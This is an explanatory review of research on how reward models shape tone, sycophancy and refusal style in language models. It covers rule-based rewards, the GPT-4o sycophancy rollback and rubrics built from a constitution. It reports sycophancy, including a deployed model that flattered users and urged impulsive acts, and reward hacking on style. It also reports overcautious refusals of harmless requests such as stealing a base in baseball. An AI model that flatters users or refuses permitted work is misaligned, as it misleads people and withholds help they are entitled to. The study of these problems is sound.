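In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an OpenAI model that became safer during reinforcement learning even though its training data covered only helpfulness and contained no unsafe requests. They suspect that the data encouraged politeness, which may be correlated with safety.

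### Which tones reward models favour

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) mostly found that reward models favoured cold answers over warm ones, which is surprising given that one reward model gave apologies an inflated score. They took 24 questions that touch on people's values, such as whether family is important, and had GPT-4o write answers on opposite sides of each. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers in 16 combinations of style: warm or cold, verbose or concise, confident or hesitant, and easy or hard to read. Two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges chose between the rewritten answers.

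Without any information about the user, the models leaned towards answers that were verbose, cold and hard to read, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. The evidence on confidence is less clear, because the results section reports a lean towards confident answers specifically for GPT-4.1 Mini, while the discussion reports a lean towards verbose and confident answers in five of the six models.

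Ghate and colleagues also gave the models a profile of a user's values and preferred style. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values but not their style, and the other matched their style but not their values. The models chose the answer with the right style about two-thirds of the time, 33 percentage points more often than the one with the right values. For one of the trained reward models, the gap was 47 points. The profiles contained about 200 statements about values and only four about style, which might have made the relevant value hard to pick out, but the models still favored style when the researchers used four of each.

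"Values" here means opinions on matters such as religion and authority, so this test doesn't show that reward models weight style above accuracy. A cold tone may also suit a question about God better than a complaint about a bill. Still, a developer who wants warm replies can't assume that an existing reward model will score them higher.

Older evidence suggests that cheerful wording can slightly mislead a reward model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied a reward model from OpenAssistant before and after it was trained on Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the score. Training on the comparisons raised the estimate for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the estimate for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. In this case, comparisons made the model's scores depend more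 on substance and less on polish.

The researchers then had a small language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive sentiment had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by a factor of 1.13 when the chosen answer became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected answer became more positive. For a pair with a 10% chance of switching, either change would raise that chance to about 11%.

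### Adding a flaw and measuring the effect

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set up a cleaner test of five possible flaws: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). For each flaw, a language model rewrote an answer to add it, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so the model's writing habits appeared in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per flaw.

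Four reward models, all trained on the same large collection of comparisons, disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs. This seems partly due to their training data. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models appear to have strengthened mild tendencies like these. On the test pairs, such flaws had an average correlation of 0.36 with one reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

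In the sycophancy comparisons, people preferred the flattering version about half the time. Reward models did so no more often, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. A reward model whose choices were unrelated to people's would disagree on about 50%, so these models had learned little about when people prefer flattery. Commercial language models acting as judges preferred the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time.

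To reduce the reliance on these flaws, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the flaw, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained on the new pairs. The reward models' scores on RewardBench stayed about the same, and their disagreement with people changed as follows:

| Flaw | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
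| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured sycophancy or lists too much in the first place. The change for sycophancy is a failure if the goal is to match what people prefer, since a reward model that penalises all flattery makes mistakes by that standard, but a developer who considers flattery a fault might welcome the change.

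None of these studies compared reward models trained with and without human demonstrations, so they can't show whether demonstrations cause any of these preferences.

### When warmth turns into agreement

Demonstrations that vary only in tone may teach a model to agree more with users as well as to be warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, reports that warmth training also made the models more sycophantic. The instructions for rewriting answers in a warmer tone called for empathy, reassurance, contractions and an inclusive "we", but required every fact to stay the same and additions to be minimal. They banned emojis and allowed a greeting only if the user had offered one.

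If the rewriting followed these instructions, false statements in the training answers can't explain the loss of reliability. One possible explanation is that the instructions also asked for answers that validate the user's feelings, and a model trained on such answers may start to validate the user's beliefs too. "It's understandable that you're worried about the vaccine" is close to "You're right to be worried about the vaccine", though only the second endorses the worry. The version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026 has a more cautious title, in which warmth training "can" reduce accuracy.

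These experiments trained policies directly. A reward model that learned the same association could pass it on to every policy trained with it, and something like this happened to OpenAI in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

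The company blamed a change in the reward. As Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports, the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Some invented scores show how that can happen:

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Reward from users' ratings | 0.2 | 1.0 |
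| Total with 20% weight on ratings | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Total with 50% weight on ratings | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Neither reward has changed between the last two rows. Once the weight on ratings passes about 43%, the flattering reply wins.

Demonstrations didn't prevent sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's description of its training, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, including human-written ones. Rewards later in training could override whatever manner those responses taught.

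Checking the tone didn't catch the problem either. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style but had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial had liked it. A flattering reply can easily pass a check for pleasant tone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. This explanation comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders can't check how much each cause contributed.

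### One refusal in two tones

Refusals show how a developer might control tone more precisely. Suppose a user writes, "My girlfriend's been acting strange. How do I get into her email without her knowing?" Here are two refusals:

- Judgemental: "Spying on your partner is disgusting, and you should be ashamed of asking. I can't help you do it."
- Neutral: "I'm sorry, but I can't help you get into her email."

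The two refusals protect the girlfriend equally well, so a reward model that scores only safety would score them the same, even though the judgemental one attacks the person who asked.

Mu and colleagues wanted their model's refusals to be neutral in tone. Their policy covered erotica, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It called for a brief apology and a plain statement that the model could not help in response to most unacceptable requests, and a gentler reply to users who talked about harming themselves. An ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness did not distinguish good refusals from bad ones, or even from answers that supplied the forbidden content.

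They could have put these rules into instructions for annotators and trained a reward model on the results. Instead, they turned the rules into 21 short statements, which they call propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology." Another concerns judgemental language that criticises the user's request or values. A language model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each relevant proposition is true. Reinforcement learning then uses the sum of two parts:

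total reward = r(prompt, answer) + Σ wᵢ × φᵢ(prompt, answer)

Here r is the learned reward model's score, φᵢ is mainly the probability that proposition i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. (The researchers also included the probabilities of five overall grades, such as "ideal".) With illustrative numbers and three propositions, the two refusals might score as follows:

| | Weight | Neutral refusal | Judgemental refusal |
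|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model's score | | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probability of an apology | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a statement of inability | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Probability of judgemental language | −2 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Total reward | | 1.74 | −0.26 |

The learned reward model slightly preferred the judgemental refusal, perhaps because it was longer, and the rules reversed the order.

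To find the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request it should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with random faults and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules determined the ranking, so nobody had to compare the answers. The weights then minimise a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

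Before the rules are added, the judgemental refusal scores 0.4 higher than the neutral one, so the loss is 1.4. With the rules, the neutral refusal scores 2.0 higher, so the loss is zero. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss stops pushing the scores apart once the better answer leads by 1.

People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grading model's instructions. The largest grading model judged the propositions correctly 94% of the time on average, and the smallest only 44%.

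### Written rules against human answers

Mu and colleagues also trained a model on human data that included something close to demonstrations. Experienced annotators sampled four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. They then supplied an ideal answer, which they could copy from a model or write themselves. The researchers treated it as a 7 in the comparisons for the reward model, and also used it for supervised fine-tuning. For medium-sized models, these are the shares of refusals in the ideal style:

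| Safety training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Human ratings and ideal answers | 53.9% | 93.8% |
| Ideal refusals written by a model, then rules in the reward | 56.2% | 76.7% |
| Ideal refusals written by a model, then a reward for helpfulness only | 56.2% | 0% |

The last row matters most for demonstrations. After fine-tuning on ideal refusals, the policy used the right style more than half the time, but reinforcement learning with a reward that ignored the style removed it completely. A developer who wants a demonstrated tone to last therefore has to make sure the reward favours it too.

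The human data produced the ideal style more often than the rules did, even though the test measured style with the same propositions as the rules. The two scored nearly the same after fine-tuning and diverged only during reinforcement learning, so the reward model trained on the ideal answers was probably responsible. This is encouraging for demonstrations, but annotators may have copied many of the ideal answers, and the reward model also learned from their ratings, so the result doesn't show what human writing itself contributed. The amount of data also mattered, since with only 518 human-labelled answers the model refused in the ideal style 1.2% of the time.

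Training on the human data also made the model answer fewer acceptable requests. In tests of the largest models, with researchers as judges, it answered 84.7% of these requests, compared with 97.0% for the model trained with rules. It was slightly safer, avoiding forbidden content in every test, while the rule-trained model did so 97.3% of the time. When a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the model trained on human data apologised and refused in the right tone for a refusal, although the request was harmless.

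An earlier version refused every acceptable request in the test set. For two thirds of the acceptable prompts, the annotators hadn't included a refusal among the bad answers, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Mu and colleagues fixed this by hand, replacing a weaker answer to each acceptable prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. This is the familiar problem of missing bad examples, in this case polite refusals of acceptable requests.

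The annotators' assumptions also affected the data. When they ranked replies about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

### Rubrics from a constitution

Mu and colleagues' twenty-one propositions can't describe everything a developer cares about. None of them covers whether an answer agrees with the user too readily, so a developer can't use their rules to tell whether the learned reward model favours flattery. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to write out the whole reward in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used Claude to turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 items, each describing one behaviour with a scale for scoring it.

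Feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft are separate items so that a developer can penalise both. A single weight couldn't do that, as with the number of apologies.

Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of the items in their experiments. Three language models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, each scored a set of answers on these items and ranked the answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a linear model to find the weights that best predicted each ranking. The main difference from OpenAI's method is that these weights came from a language model's preferences, which could depart from the constitution. In OpenAI's method, the rules themselves determined which answer was better.

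The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's fitted weight on it was positive, so sycophancy raised the reward. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model might contain the same fault without anyone noticing, but in the rubric it appears as a weight with the wrong sign, which a developer can change.

Sycophancy is difficult to grade from a single answer, since someone who praises a poem may sincerely like it. The grader therefore compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checked whether the verdict had changed. To test the trained models, the researchers asked them to rate the same text from 1 to 5 after users said they liked it and after users said they disliked it. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. It also worked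 on arguments, although the models had trained only on poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the difference remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

A rubric also limits what a reward model can learn from bad labels. When Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to the preference labels for job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policy, while rubric-based ones passed on very little. The same limit should give some protection against authorship cues, as PARED's eight features did.

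It is unclear whether these benefits would survive stronger training. The researchers used each reward to pick the best answer from a fixed set, then fine-tuned the policy on those answers. They did not use reinforcement learning, in which the policy could have learned to produce answers that the grader wrongly scores highly.

### What to put in a rule and what to demonstrate

Written rules work best when a developer knows exactly which responses are acceptable. Mu and colleagues' rules for self-harm require something like "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way" but count "I'm really bummed to hear you say that" as a fault, because in the second the model claims to have human feelings. A reward model might need many pairs of demonstrations to learn this distinction, and could easily learn to penalize "bummed" for being too informal instead. A developer can also write a rule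 against threats before any annotator has seen the policy make one. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the rule in an afternoon, and can write different rules for different audiences, much as PARED learned separate rewards for adults and children.

Demonstrations are better at showing what nobody has yet put into words. Suppose a customer writes, "My dog died this morning and I need to cancel his insurance." Here are two replies:

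- "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way. To cancel the policy, please complete the attached form."
- "I'm so sorry about your dog. I've cancelled the policy from today, so you don't need to do anything else."

Both replies contain an empathetic apology and neither judges the customer, so they would score about equally under a rule about apologies. The second is kinder, partly because it mentions the dog and spares the customer a form. A developer could turn each of these points into a rule, but only after someone has written the reply and someone else has noticed why it works. Mu and colleagues accept that explicit rules are harder to write for subjective qualities, such as what makes a good essay, and suggest using human preference data for those instead.

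They also added their rules to the reward model trained on human ratings and ideal answers. Compared with that reward model alone, this reduced unnecessary refusals by 16 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of refusals in the ideal style from 93.8% to 83.5%.
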